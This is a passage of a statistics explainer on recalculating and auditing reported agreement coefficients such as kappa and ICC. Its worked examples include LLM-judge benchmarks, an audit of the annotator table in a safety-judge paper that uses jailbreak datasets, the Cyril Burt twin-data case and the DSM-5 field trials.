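A chance agreement (p_e) of 0.69 is not possible with balanced labels. Chance agreement is an average of the human label shares, weighted by how often the judge uses each label, so it can't exceed the largest human share. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting position bias in LLM judges, used a smaller, cleaned version of MT-Bench with 432 human labels for A, 410 for B and 357 ties, so the largest share was 36 percent. For p_e to reach 0.69, people would have had to choose one label at least 69 percent of the time.

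The appendix to *Reliability without Validity* offers a probable explanation. It defines exact match as "tie-excluded", following an earlier convention, while it defines kappa as the standard two-rater formula and mentions no exclusion. If kappa covers all the comparisons, including the ties, the two figures describe different sets of items. This invented table of 1,000 comparisons reproduces both of them:

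| | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: A | 276 | 49 | 25 | 350 |
| Human: B | 49 | 276 | 25 | 350 |
| Human: tie | 87 | 88 | 125 | 300 |
| Total | 412 | 413 | 175 | 1,000 |

The raters agree on 677 of the 1,000 comparisons (0.68). Chance agreement is 0.34, so kappa is 0.51. Neither rater called a tie on 650 of the comparisons, and they agree on 552 of those (0.849). A consistent report would pair agreement of 0.68 with a kappa of 0.51 for all items, or agreement of 0.85 with a kappa of 0.70 for the items without ties. On this reading, leaving out the ties accounts for about half of the 34-point gap between 0.85 and 0.51, and chance correction accounts for the other half.

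The pattern holds for the other judges. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges' figures imply chance agreements from 0.66 to 0.72. On RewardBench, where people only labelled which of two answers was better and the team randomised the answer order, the implied values are between 0.50 and 0.60, close to the 0.50 expected from two balanced labels. On JudgeBench, which also has two labels, they run from 0.50 to 0.77, although every judge saw the same 350 items. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher exact match there than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.964 against 0.956) but a lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875). This could happen if the judges called different numbers of ties, but confirming it would require the full tables.

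The kappas may well be right, and a kappa near 0.5 is a reasonable summary of how well these judges match people on MT-Bench when ties count. Reporting a chance-corrected figure next to exact match is still good advice. But the claim that chance alone makes exact match overstate agreement by 33 to 41 points on that benchmark needs correcting.

### How common these errors are

Zaki and colleagues searched five databases for studies published from 2007 to 2009 that tested the reliability of medical instruments with numerical readings, and 42 met their criteria. Eight of the 42 (19 percent) used methods the reviewers considered inappropriate. With so few studies, the 95 percent interval for that share is about 10 to 33 percent.

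The 19 percent figure depends on what counts as an error. The reviewers classed a study as inappropriate if it relied only on a correlation coefficient, a comparison of averages or the Bland–Altman limits of agreement, which give a range that should contain most differences between two measurements. Many statisticians would accept the limits of agreement as a useful measure of error in the original units, so the figure may be too high for outright mistakes. It also leaves out incomplete reporting, which was more frequent. Only seven of the 25 studies that used an ICC gave its type and a confidence interval. The reviewers did not recalculate any coefficients, so their count excludes arithmetic mistakes and mismatched items.

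Rao and Callison-Burch examined how 24 papers on LLM judges and evaluators report agreement. Some papers left out ties, refusals and invalid answers, while others counted them under another label, and hardly any explained the choice. The paper that introduced MT-Bench is an exception, since it reports agreement both with and without ties. In most of the papers, a reader could not check whether two reported figures cover the same items. The audit did not count calculation errors.

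## Recalculating a reported coefficient from the other numbers in a paper

Readers seldom have the ratings behind a coefficient, but a paper usually reports several figures that depend on one another, such as the number of items, the observed agreement, kappa and a confidence interval. An error in one often makes it inconsistent with the others. The checks below require only a calculator, the numbers of items, raters and possible labels, and a rough idea of how often the raters used each label.

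### Percentages and counts

Observed agreement between two raters is the number of items they agree on, which must be a whole number, divided by the total number of items, n. To check a reported percentage, a reader can multiply it by n, then divide the whole numbers on either side of the result by n. For 90 percent of 15 items, 15 × 0.90 = 13.5, and the nearest possible results are 13/15 = 87 percent and 14/15 = 93 percent, so 90 percent is impossible.

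With 15 items, only 16 of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 are possible, so the check catches most wrong figures. With 50 items, 51 are possible, and with 100 or more, all of them are. If a paper reports percentages to one decimal place, the check can be used for samples up to just under 1,000.

The possible values are different when three raters choose between two labels and the paper reports the share of rater pairs that agree. On each item, either all three pairs agree or only one does, so the share moves in steps of 2/(3n), where n is the number of items. With 15 items, pairwise agreement can be 91 percent but not 93 percent, whereas with two raters it can be 93 percent but not 91 percent.

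An impossible percentage often has a simple explanation, such as skipped items. If the raters skipped five of the 15 items and agreed on nine of the other ten, 90 percent is correct, but its n is 10 rather than the stated 15.

### The highest kappa that a given agreement allows

Kappa can never exceed the observed agreement from which it was calculated, because the gap between them can't be negative:

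p_o − kappa = p_e(1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)

If a paper reports a kappa higher than its percent agreement, the percentage probably counts only items on which every rater agreed, as with the six psychiatrists' diagnoses. Alternatively, the kappa may be weighted.

For two raters and two labels, the limit is stricter. Kappa is highest when chance agreement is lowest, and the observed agreement limits how low that can be. The two raters' shares of "unsafe" labels can differ by at most 1 − p_o, the share of items on which they disagree. Chance agreement reaches its minimum when all the disagreements go in the same direction and the two raters' shares average one half:

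lowest p_e = (1 − (1 − p_o)²) / 2

Putting this into the formula for kappa gives:

highest kappa = p_o² / (1 + (1 − p_o)²)

At 90 percent agreement, the highest possible kappa is 0.81/1.01 = 0.80. Two raters reach it if one marks 55 of 100 responses unsafe and the other marks only 45 of those 55 unsafe. The lowest possible kappa, −(1 − p_o)/(1 + p_o), occurs when the raters never agree on one of the labels and their disagreements are split equally between the two directions.

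| Observed agreement | Lowest possible kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.11 | 0.62 |
| 85% | −0.08 | 0.71 |
| 90% | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| 95% | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| 98% | −0.01 | 0.96 |

A paper that reports 90 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.85 for safe and unsafe labels therefore contains an error or an unstated detail, such as a third label for unclear cases. With more labels, chance agreement can be lower, so kappa can come closer to the observed agreement. If the raters used ten labels equally often, 90 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.89.

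### The label mix behind a kappa

The chance agreement implied by a paper's two figures, which exposed the mismatch on MT-Bench in the comparison of LLM judges, is:

p_e = (p_o − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

With two labels, a reader can turn this into a label mix. If both raters use the labels in about the same proportions, and q is the share of the more common label, then p_e = q² + (1 − q)², which gives:

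q = (1 + √(2p_e − 1)) / 2

Suppose two raters agree on 95 percent of responses with a kappa of 0.85. The implied p_e is 0.10/0.15 = 0.67, and q is 0.79. If the paper describes a sample that is half safe and half unsafe, the figures don't fit that description. A p_e well below 0.50 means the raters used the two labels in different proportions, so the formula for q doesn't apply.

Rounding limits how precise this check can be. An agreement printed as 0.95 could be anything from 0.945 to 0.955, and a kappa printed as 0.85 could be anything from 0.845 to 0.855, so the implied p_e lies between 0.62 and 0.71 and q between 0.75 and 0.82. Those ranges are still narrow enough to rule out an even split. But if the agreement is 0.99 and kappa is 0.97, p_e could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.86, and the check is useless.

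### Retest correlations and standard deviations

The correlation between a test and its retest depends on three standard deviations: those of the first scores (s₁), the second scores (s₂) and the differences between them (s_d).

r = (s₁² + s₂² − s_d²) / (2 × s₁ × s₂)

With standard deviations of 10 and 12 and a standard deviation of 5 for the differences, r = (100 + 144 − 25)/240 = 0.91. The standard deviation of the differences can't be smaller than the gap between the other two or larger than their sum. If a paper gives standard deviations of 10 and 12 but 1.5 for the differences, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

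Many papers leave out s_d but report a paired t-test, from which a reader can recover it:

s_d = difference between the averages × √n / t

The invented blood pressure readings of Zaki and colleagues make a good test of this calculation. For ten patients, the standard deviations were 9 and 17, the averages differed by 5.3 points, and p was 0.083. That p-value corresponds to a t of about 1.95, so the standard deviation of the differences is s_d = 5.3 × √10/1.95 = 8.6, and the correlation is r = (81 + 289 − 74)/306 = 0.97. The printed value was 0.98, and rounding in the standard deviations easily accounts for the difference.

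The same three numbers give the single-rating consistency ICC for two sets of scores:

consistency ICC = (s₁² + s₂² − s_d²) / (s₁² + s₂²)

The single-rating consistency ICC here is 296/370 = 0.80, which matches the printed value. It has the same numerator as Pearson's r and its denominator is never smaller, so with two sets of scores a positive ICC of this form can't be higher than r. If a paper reports an ICC higher than r, it is probably the average-rating form.

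A reported standard error of measurement also lets a reader check the ICC, because ICC = 1 − (standard error of measurement / standard deviation)². Suppose a paper gives a standard deviation of 10, an ICC of 0.90 and a standard error of measurement of 1.0. That ICC implies a standard error of 3.2, while a standard error of 1.0 would require an ICC of 0.99. If the study had 100 items, the analyst probably reported the standard error of the mean (10/√100 = 1.0), which is also abbreviated SEM.

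### Confidence intervals

The interval for a consistency ICC follows from the ICC itself, the number of items n and the number of raters k. The first step recovers the ratio of the between-item mean square to the residual mean square:

F = (1 + (k − 1) × ICC) / (1 − ICC)

The limits are then:

lower limit = (F/a − 1) / (F/a + k − 1)

upper limit = (F × b − 1) / (F × b + k − 1)

Here a is the 97.5th percentile of the F distribution with n − 1 and (n − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom, and b is the same percentile with the two degrees of freedom swapped. Any spreadsheet can calculate both. For an ICC of 0.90 from 30 items and two raters, F is 19 and both percentiles are 2.10, so the interval runs from 0.80 to 0.95.

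If such a paper reported an interval of 0.88 to 0.92, that precision would require about 340 items. The analyst might have counted repeated ratings as new items. The interval's symmetry is also a warning sign, because a correct interval around a high ICC extends further below the estimate than above it.

The formula is for single ratings. For an average-rating ICC, the reader can convert the estimate and both limits to single-rating values with the reversed Spearman–Brown formula. Absolute-agreement intervals also depend on how much the raters differ in harshness and are usually wider. The ankle test by Warneke and colleagues, with 114 athletes and an ICC of 0.94, passes this check. The formula gives an interval of 0.91 to 0.96 with two measurements per athlete and 0.92 to 0.96 with three, and the printed interval was 0.92 to 0.96.

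### An audit of one annotator table

In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which two language-model agents argue about whether a chatbot's response breaks a written safety policy and a third gives the verdict. To test it, they assembled 850 responses in nine sets, most named after a jailbreak method (a way of getting a model to ignore its safety training). Three annotators labelled the responses, and the team used the majority label as the correct answer when comparing 23 automatic judges. The figures here are from the first version, which they posted on 26 February 2026 while the paper was under review, so a later version may correct them.

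Some simple recalculations match the reported figures. A legal expert agreed with 93.9 percent of the system's verdicts on 33 cases about privacy and copyright, which is 31 of 33. The nine Fleiss' kappa values in the annotator table average 0.786, as printed.

Two of those nine kappas, for the Alpaca and Adaptive Attacks sets, are reported as 1.000 but should be undefined. The annotators agreed on every response in both sets, and each set has only one label, which makes kappa 0/0. No Alpaca response was unsafe, since several judges reached 100 percent accuracy there without catching any unsafe responses. Every Adaptive Attacks response was unsafe, since each judge's accuracy there equals its recall, the share of unsafe responses it caught. The average of the other seven kappas is 5.074/7 = 0.725. This average and the average of all nine are both "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

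A single kappa for all 850 responses would be defined, and the printed figures give a value of about 0.82. But the large differences between sets would raise that value without reflecting the annotators' reliability.

The other seven sets allow a stricter test, which compares the share of unsafe responses implied by the annotators' agreement with the number implied by the judges' results. Let U be the share of responses on which all three annotators agreed. On the rest, one of the three pairs of annotators agreed, so pairwise agreement is p_o = U + (1 − U)/3. For two labels, Fleiss' chance agreement is 1 − 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of all ratings that are "unsafe". Putting both into the formula for kappa and solving for q gives:

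q(1 − q) = (1 − U) / (3 × (1 − kappa))

q = (1 ± √(1 − 4q(1 − q))) / 2

For the GCG set, U is 0.80 and kappa is 0.725, so q(1 − q) = 0.20/(3 × 0.275) = 0.242 and q is 0.41 or 0.59. Swapping the two labels doesn't change kappa, so kappa can't show which value is right.

The judges' results give a separate count. They include accuracy, recall and F1, a score that combines the unsafe responses a judge caught with its errors of both kinds: F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + errors). Rearranged:

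caught = F1 × errors / (2 × (1 − F1))

unsafe responses = caught / recall

The classifier LlamaGuard 4 had an accuracy of 0.76 on the GCG set, which means 24 errors in 100 responses. Its F1 of 0.745 implies that it caught 0.745 × 24/(2 × 0.255) ≈ 35 unsafe responses, and its recall of 0.875 implies that there were 35/0.875 = 40 unsafe responses in total.

| Set (100 responses each) | Fleiss' kappa | Unanimous | "Unsafe" share of ratings, from kappa | Unsafe responses, from the judges' results |
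|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.725 | 80% | 41% | 40 |
| TAP | 0.855 | 90% | 36% | 36 |
| PAIR | 0.893 | 93% | 32% | 33 |
| DrAttack | 0.826 | 87% | 53% | 54 |
| AutoDAN | 0.773 | 83% | 52% | 54 |
| Puzzler | 0.475 | 64% | 65% | 74 |
| DAN | 0.527 | 92% | 6% | 54 |

The table shows whichever of the two values of q is closer to the last column. The two columns needn't match exactly, because one counts ratings and the other counts majority labels. In the Puzzler set, for example, the annotators split two to one on 36 responses. If all three called 42 responses unsafe, two called another 32 unsafe, and only one called another 4 unsafe, then 65 percent of the ratings would be unsafe, compared with 74 percent of the majority labels.

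The figures for the DAN set don't fit together. A kappa of 0.527 with 92 percent unanimity requires 18 "unsafe" ratings out of 300, or 282 if the labels are swapped. If 54 of the 100 responses were unsafe, the same unanimity would give a kappa of about 0.89.

These calculations assume three ratings per response, but the table's caption mentions a minimum of two raters. Assuming two ratings doesn't resolve the mismatch. The 3 in the formula becomes a 2, and q(1 − q) then exceeds its maximum possible value of 0.25 for six of the seven sets. For DAN, the share would be 9 percent, still far from 54 percent.

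For each of the 23 judges, the accuracy, F1, recall and F2 (a version of F1 that gives recall more weight) reported for DAN are identical to those for AutoDAN. So the 54 unsafe responses in the DAN row are actually AutoDAN's.

Another table in the paper totals the judges' results over all nine sets and lists 345 unsafe responses. The eight sets other than DAN account for 54 + 54 + 50 + 40 + 33 + 74 + 36 + 0 = 341, which leaves four for DAN. Four also fits the kappa exactly if three responses were unsafe by unanimous vote, one was unsafe by two votes to one, and seven more had a single "unsafe" vote, for a total of 3 × 3 + 2 + 7 = 18 "unsafe" votes.

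The kappa for DAN is therefore probably right, and the DAN results for the judges were probably copied from the AutoDAN column by mistake. The combined results don't seem to be affected, since they contain four unsafe DAN responses rather than 54.

Subtracting the other eight sets from the combined table gives an estimate of the correct DAN column. By this estimate, the version of CourtGuard with the highest combined recall caught all four unsafe responses and wrongly flagged six safe ones, for an accuracy of 94 percent and an F1 of 0.57. The paper reports 87 percent and 0.881. LlamaGuard 4, which the paper describes as adequate on direct jailbreaks such as AutoDAN and DAN, caught three of the four and wrongly flagged 13 safe ones, so its F1 on DAN would be 0.30 instead of the reported 0.879.

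The combined table lists a "valid count" of at most 795 responses per judge, but every judge's results add up to 850, a discrepancy that remains unexplained.

With the three annotators' separate labels for the 850 responses, anyone could recalculate every kappa and count the unsafe responses in each set, which would settle nearly all of these questions. The judges' original verdicts on the DAN responses would settle the rest. Suleymanov and colleagues link to a repository with their datasets and model outputs, so a correction may take little work. In the meantime, a reader can rely on the annotators' kappas for six sets. The DAN kappa is probably correct too, but it is based on so few unsafe responses that it is weak evidence of how well the annotators recognise them.

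### Coefficients that stay the same as the data grow

A repeated value can be suspicious even if each figure is possible on its own. When researchers add new cases to a sample, the correlation should move a little. If the old sample had n cases and the enlarged one has N, including the old ones, the typical size of the change is:

typical change in r = (1 − r²) × √(1/n − 1/N)

The best-known example is from Cyril Burt, a British psychologist who studied how far intelligence is inherited. He relied mainly on comparing identical twins who had grown up in separate homes. The correlation between two twins' scores works like a reliability coefficient, with the twins in place of two raters. *IQ and science* (Jensen, 1991) gives this correlation as 0.77 in his final sample of 53 pairs. In 1974, three years after Burt died, the psychologist Leon Kamin pointed out that Burt had reported the same correlations,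 to three decimal places, in papers with different numbers of twins. *Cyril Burt Reconsidered* (McLachlan, 1993) gives these correlations as 0.771 for separated twins and 0.925 for twins raised together.

Suppose an earlier paper covered 21 of the 53 pairs. The typical change in the correlation would then be (1 − 0.771²) × √(1/21 − 1/53) = 0.07. The chance of getting the same correlation to three decimals is about the width of the rounding interval, 0.001, divided by 2.5 times the typical change, or roughly 1 in 170. That is unlikely but possible for one correlation. One match in a long list would be unremarkable, since with 60 correlations there is about a 30 percent chance of at least one. The case against Burt's figures was stronger because his central result repeated, along with the one he compared it with.

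Burt's defenders replied that some papers only reprinted earlier tables. McLachlan accepts this, but argues that an author who reprints a table has to say so, keep old and new data apart and give the number of cases behind each figure, none of which Burt did in the papers at issue. The defenders also argued that someone with Burt's statistical skill would never have invented data so clumsily. McLachlan answers that an act being foolish doesn't prove that nobody did it.

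The dispute soon went beyond arithmetic, as journalists and colleagues could not trace two women whom Burt had named as collaborators. His biographer Leslie Hearnshaw studied his private papers and concluded in 1979 that he had committed fraud. *Fixing it for heredity*, in the London Review of Books, reports that most psychologists accepted this until Robert Joynson re-examined the case in 1989 and judged the accusations ill-founded. Ronald Fletcher published another defence in 1991. McLachlan notes that both nevertheless concede that Burt wrote papers and letters to journals under false names.

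Whether Burt intended to deceive matters little to anyone who wants to use his correlations. McLachlan thinks that Burt either committed fraud or failed to meet basic scientific standards, and that one can assess the work without deciding which. Burt gave no clear account of when, how or by whom the twins were tested. Joseph (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart*, lists five other studies that published IQ correlations for separated twins and notes that Burt's is no longer part of that literature. Supporters have pointed out that other studies found correlations close to his. Those studies are evidence about twins, but they don't make Burt's figures usable, because a number can be close to the truth without any data behind it.

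The practical way to look for such repeats is to list every reported value next to its sample size. Jensen (1974), in *Kinship correlations reported by Sir Cyril Burt*, did this for thirty years of Burt's publications and noted misprints and inconsistencies along the way. The same list is useful for an LLM judge whose developers report its agreement with humans again and again as they collect more labels. For kappa, the typical change is:

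typical change in kappa = √(p_o(1 − p_o)) / (1 − p_e) × √(1/n − 1/N)

With 90 percent agreement and evenly split labels, kappa typically changes by 0.03 when the sample grows from 200 to 400 responses. The probability that it stays the same to three decimals is a little over 1 percent. It stays the same to two decimals about 13 percent of the time, so a match at that precision isn't evidence of an error by itself.

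### Automated checks

Researchers who study errors in published papers have turned several checks like these into standard tools. The one most similar to the percentage check is the GRIM test (Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means), by Nicholas Brown and James Heathers, which tests whether a reported average of whole-number scores is possible for the stated sample size. If 15 responses receive scores from 1 to 5, their average can be 51/15 = 3.40 or 52/15 = 3.47 but not 3.45. For an average reported to two decimals, the test works only with fewer than 100 responses.

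Another tool, statcheck, recalculates p-values. Michèle Nuijten and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as an R package. According to Pleunes (2025), in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, the software converts a paper to plain text, searches for test results in American Psychological Association format, calculates the range of p-values that the rounded test statistic allows, and flags any reported p-value outside that range. For a t of 1.96 with 30 degrees of freedom, the range is 0.0587 to 0.0600. According to studies that Pleunes cites, roughly half of published psychology papers contain at least one inconsistent result, and around one in seven contains one that changes whether the result is statistically significant.

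Statcheck has limited use for reliability studies. It can check the p-value of a retest correlation reported as a Pearson correlation, but that p-value only tests whether the correlation is zero, which is hardly in doubt for a retest. The software doesn't check kappa or the ICC. It also finds only about 61 percent of the results it is meant to check, because it misses any that depart from the required format.

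Pleunes tried to get around such limits by having a language model extract the numbers. The AI version of statcheck was 97 to 99 percent accurate and found 98.4 percent of the results in a set of articles whose web versions contained all of them. The AI version of GRIM did poorly. The average, the sample size and the fact that the scores are whole numbers often appear in different parts of a paper, and the model frequently couldn't tell whether the test applied.

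An automatic check of kappa would face the same difficulty, because the CourtGuard audit used numbers from four tables and a caption. But the experiment dates from the first half of 2025, and language models have improved a lot since then, so its GRIM result probably understates what such a tool could do now.

Heathers collected the main techniques in a free handbook, *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience*, in February 2025. Motulsky's *Book Review* describes it as 62 pages that progress from checking that percentages add up to 100 to more elaborate tests, with R code for each. One test, SPRITE, searches for sets of raw scores that would produce a reported average and standard deviation. If it finds none, the reported figures can't be right. Otherwise, a reader can check whether the sets look implausible, for example because nearly every response would need the top score. The handbook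 also covers how to decide which papers to examine closely, which matters because an audit like the one of CourtGuard takes hours and most papers will turn out to be fine.

### False alarms and missed errors

Rounding is the most common cause of false alarms, so each check should use the lowest and highest values that could round to each printed figure. The paper passes if any combination of these values makes the reported figures consistent. Missing data are harder to handle, because the percentages, the kappa and the interval may each be correct but cover slightly different items.

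Recalculation can also make correct values look like errors. Pleunes notes that statcheck wrongly flags p-values that researchers have correctly adjusted for multiple tests. Similarly, a weighted kappa reported without mention of the weights can exceed the limit for unweighted kappa and still be correct.

Running more checks makes a false alarm more likely. If each of 20 independent checks on a sound paper has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 33 percent chance of at least one. A single small mismatch is therefore a reason to ask the authors about it. As Motulsky says of Heathers' approach, an inconsistency doesn't prove misconduct. The most useful thing to request is usually the table of counts or the individual ratings, since either makes most of the formulas above unnecessary.

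The checks can also miss serious problems because they only compare printed numbers with one another. They can't detect a mistake that the analyst made before calculating those numbers. If someone pastes the first rater's labels over the second rater's and changes a few, the agreement, the kappa and the interval will still be consistent. The same is true if someone invents the ratings and calculates the statistics with software. Fabricated figures usually fail these checks only if the person made them up one at a time or edited some and forgot others. Genuine ratings also pass when the second rater could see the first rater's answers.

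## Study designs that make agreement easy, and what reviewing standards ask about them

A published coefficient can be calculated correctly and still be too high if the second rater could see the first rater's answers, or if the raters discussed the items, practised on them beforehand or remembered their earlier answers. A reviewer can learn whether any of this happened only from the study's description or its authors.

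### Raters who see each other's answers

Suppose the second rater copies the first rater's label on some share c of the items, regardless of how hard they are, and judges the rest alone. Copying removes that share of the disagreements. If the mix of labels stays the same:

reported kappa = c + (1 − c) × independent kappa

| Share of items copied | Independent kappa 0.40 | Independent kappa 0.60 | Independent kappa 0.80 |
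|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A published kappa of 0.80 could come from two good raters who worked independently. It could also come from mediocre raters, who would have reached only 0.60 independently, if one copied half of the other's labels, or from poor raters, who would have reached only 0.20, if one copied three quarters.

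Often the second rater reviews existing labels and changes the ones that look wrong, which is a subtler form of copying. The expert who changed 16 of the 120 scores in the study by Giovanny and colleagues may have worked this way. If so, the 87 percent agreement measures how often the expert found a score acceptable, which is an easier test than arriving at the same score without seeing it first.

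### Agreement after discussion, and on practice items

Many teams settle disagreements by discussion and keep one consensus label per item. This is a sensible way to produce final labels, but a coefficient calculated after the discussion mostly measures what share of their disagreements the raters resolved. The formula for copying applies here, with c as that share. If two raters disagree on 20 of 100 evenly split items, kappa is 0.60. If they resolve 15 of the 20, kappa rises to 0.90.

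*Bifactor exploratory structural equation modeling*, a meta-analysis of how well a family of statistical models fits data, shows why it matters whether kappa is calculated before or after coders settle their conflicts. Two coders searched and coded the studies independently, then resolved conflicts by discussion. For the decision on which studies were eligible, kappa was 1.000 with a 95 percent interval from 1.000 to 1.000. The interval has zero width because the usual standard error is zero when agreement is perfect, so it doesn't reflect the uncertainty in kappa. The coders may have agreed on every study, especially if few were left to decide on, but labels from after the discussion would give the same result. Kappa for screening was 0.881. Full consensus would have made it 1, so the team probably calculated at least that one before settling every conflict.

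To measure the reliability of consensus labels, a team needs a second group of raters to label the same items and hold their own discussion. The team then measures agreement between the two groups' consensus labels.

Practice items can also inflate reliability estimates if they stay in the reliability sample. Suppose the raters discussed 30 of 100 items during training and agree on 98 percent of those but only 80 percent of the other 70. Overall agreement is 85 percent. If the labels are evenly split, kappa is 0.71 for all 100 items but 0.60 for the 70 new ones.

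### Retests that come too soon

A person who fills in a questionnaire twice in one afternoon may remember their first answers and repeat them, including the careless ones. Suppose the real variance between people is 6 and the error variance is 4, so the reliability is 0.60. If memory carries half of the error variance over to the second set of answers, that half looks like real differences between people, and the retest correlation becomes (6 + 2) / 10 = 0.80.

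Waiting longer weakens the memory but gives people time to change. If their real values on the two occasions correlate at 0.80, the retest correlation falls to 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, although the questionnaire is as good as before. With three occasions, a team can separate change from error:

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second occasions, and so on. If each step brings the same amount of change, r₁₂, r₂₃ and r₁₃ are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.38, and the formula gives 0.60. It assumes that reliability is constant, that change builds up steadily and that nobody remembers earlier answers, so it can't correct the estimate from a study with a very short interval.

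Raters who score the same items twice can also remember them. Shuffling the items and hiding the earlier scores helps, but raters can still easily recognise distinctive items. Memory is not a problem in repeat runs of an LLM judge that has no access to its earlier outputs, though these runs raise other issues.

The practical effect of the retest interval is uncertain. *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders*, a meta-analysis of 57 studies, found moderate reliability that varied greatly between studies. According to a summary by the assessment company NovoPsych, *Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews in Behavioural Health*, neither the retest interval nor whether the second interview was independent explained a significant part of that variation for mental disorders. This is some evidence against a large effect, but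 a comparison across studies that also differ in patients, interviewers and disorders can easily miss a moderate one.

### One recording or two interviews

When two raters score the same recorded interview, they hear the same questions and answers, so their agreement shows how consistently they interpret that material. It leaves out differences that arise when another interviewer asks different follow-up questions, or when the patient describes the same symptoms differently on another day.

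*Method Matters* (Chmielewski, Clark and colleagues, 2015) measured how study design affects agreement between raters on psychiatric diagnoses. Interviewers diagnosed 339 patients with a structured interview, in which the questions and their order are largely fixed. For 49 patients, a second rater made a diagnosis from the audio recording. For 218 patients, an independent interviewer conducted a new interview.

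| Method | Patients | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Second rater listens to the recording | 49 | 0.80 |
| Second interviewer conducts a new interview | 218 | 0.47 |

The raters' disagreement was 0.53 times the level expected by chance with separate interviews and 0.20 times that level with recordings. Disagreement was therefore roughly 60 percent lower when the raters shared a recording. This is approximate because the two figures are averages over several diagnoses and come from different numbers of patients.

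Changes in the patients' condition between interviews are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Chmielewski and colleagues found that patients' own reports of their symptoms were highly stable, and that changes in those reports were unrelated to changes in diagnosis.

The kappa of 0.80 is imprecise because it comes from only 49 recordings. For a single diagnosis that a fifth of patients have, a kappa of 0.80 from 49 patients has a 95 percent interval of about ±0.21. An average over several diagnoses is more precise, and a gap of 0.33 is large.

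Not every study with two interviews finds reliability as low as 0.47. Brown, Di Nardo and colleagues (2001), in *Reliability of DSM-IV Anxiety and Mood Disorders*, gave 362 outpatients two independent structured interviews and found good to excellent reliability. In the meta-analysis of 57 studies, average kappas for groups of mental disorders ranged from 0.55 for psychoses outside the mood disorders to 0.74 for bipolar disorder. The recording method probably inflates kappa by an amount that depends on the patients, interviewers and disorder.

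Papers still commonly report the easier figure. *Self-reported emotion regulation difficulties are associated with mood* reports a kappa of 0.85 for primary diagnoses, based on two raters coding 10 percent of the diagnostic interviews from audio recordings. It also gives retest kappas from 0.35 to 0.94 for the interview it used. Readers need the retest figures to judge whether another interviewer would have reached the same diagnosis.

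Having raters score the same recordings is the right design when the instrument is meant for scoring recordings. Bobak, Barr and O'Malley (2018), in *Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient that overcomes common assumption violations*, analysed an instrument that trained observers use to score how far doctors involve patients in decisions. Two raters independently scored recordings of 311 consultations from three groups of patients, and the estimated ICCs for the groups were 0.82, 0.30 and 0.64. These ICCs describe how reliably the raters scored each group's recorded consultations, which is the instrument's intended use.

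### The dispute over the DSM-5 field trials

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) is the American Psychiatric Association's handbook of diagnoses. Before publishing the fifth edition, DSM-5, the association tested how well clinicians agreed when they used it. At eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada, pairs of clinicians interviewed the same patients on separate occasions without knowing any previous diagnosis. The results, in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, were lower than many psychiatrists expected:

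| Kappa | Label in the field trials | Number of diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60–0.79 | very good | 5 |
| 0.40–0.59 | good | 9 |
| 0.20–0.39 | questionable | 6 |
| Below 0.20 | unacceptable | 3 |

Major depression in adults had a pooled kappa of 0.28, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.35. Its criteria had not changed since DSM-IV, so new wording can't explain the low value.

Before the DSM-5 reliability results came out, Helena Kraemer and colleagues wrote that a kappa above 0.8 for a DSM-5 diagnosis "would be almost miraculous" and that 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012), in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, objected that psychiatric researchers had long treated values below 0.4 as poor. Two of them had run the DSM-III trials, where the overall kappa for the main group of disorders was 0.66 among patients whom two clinicians interviewed separately. They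 concluded that clinicians in ordinary practice could reach at least 0.6.

The published reply questioned the 0.66. In the DSM-III trials, clinicians chose which patients to evaluate, and the organisers trusted them to work independently and to report every result. Only three diagnostic groups had 25 or more cases, with kappas of 0.54, 0.59 and 0.65. Four kappas of 1.00 were each based on three or fewer cases. The DSM-5 organisers instead assigned patients to clinicians at random, and the clinicians entered their diagnoses directly into a central system.

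These objections are reasons to doubt that the study could have reached 0.66 under stricter conditions, but they don't show how much lower the figure would have been. The recording problem doesn't apply, because Spitzer and colleagues excluded from their figure the third of DSM-III patients for whom two clinicians rated the same interview.

They also don't settle what should count as acceptable. A kappa of 0.28 leaves the same uncertainty about a patient's diagnosis whatever label it gets, and a label based on the agreement clinicians usually reach is little help in judging whether that agreement is good enough for treatment decisions. In the field-trial results, however, kappas of 0.20 to 0.39 were labelled "questionable", a less favourable word than the earlier "acceptable".

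Other features of the DSM-5 trials could have lowered kappa. The clinicians used their usual interviews rather than structured ones, and the organisers included patients with several disorders or an unclear clinical picture, whom earlier trials had often excluded. Chmielewski and colleagues got their 0.47 with structured interviews, so a lack of structure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kappa also differed a great deal between sites. For bipolar I disorder, it was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 at the University of Texas at San Antonio.

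### What the reviewing standards cover

Reviewers can draw on three published guides. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (Kottner, Audigé and colleagues, 2011) lists 15 things that authors should report. The *COSMIN Risk of Bias tool to assess the quality of studies* (Mokkink, Boers and colleagues, 2020) provides questions for judging whether a study's design or analysis biased its result. It comes from COSMIN, a project on choosing health measurement instruments. Koo and Li's guideline covers how to report and interpret one coefficient, the ICC.

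| Topic | GRRAS | COSMIN tool | Koo and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
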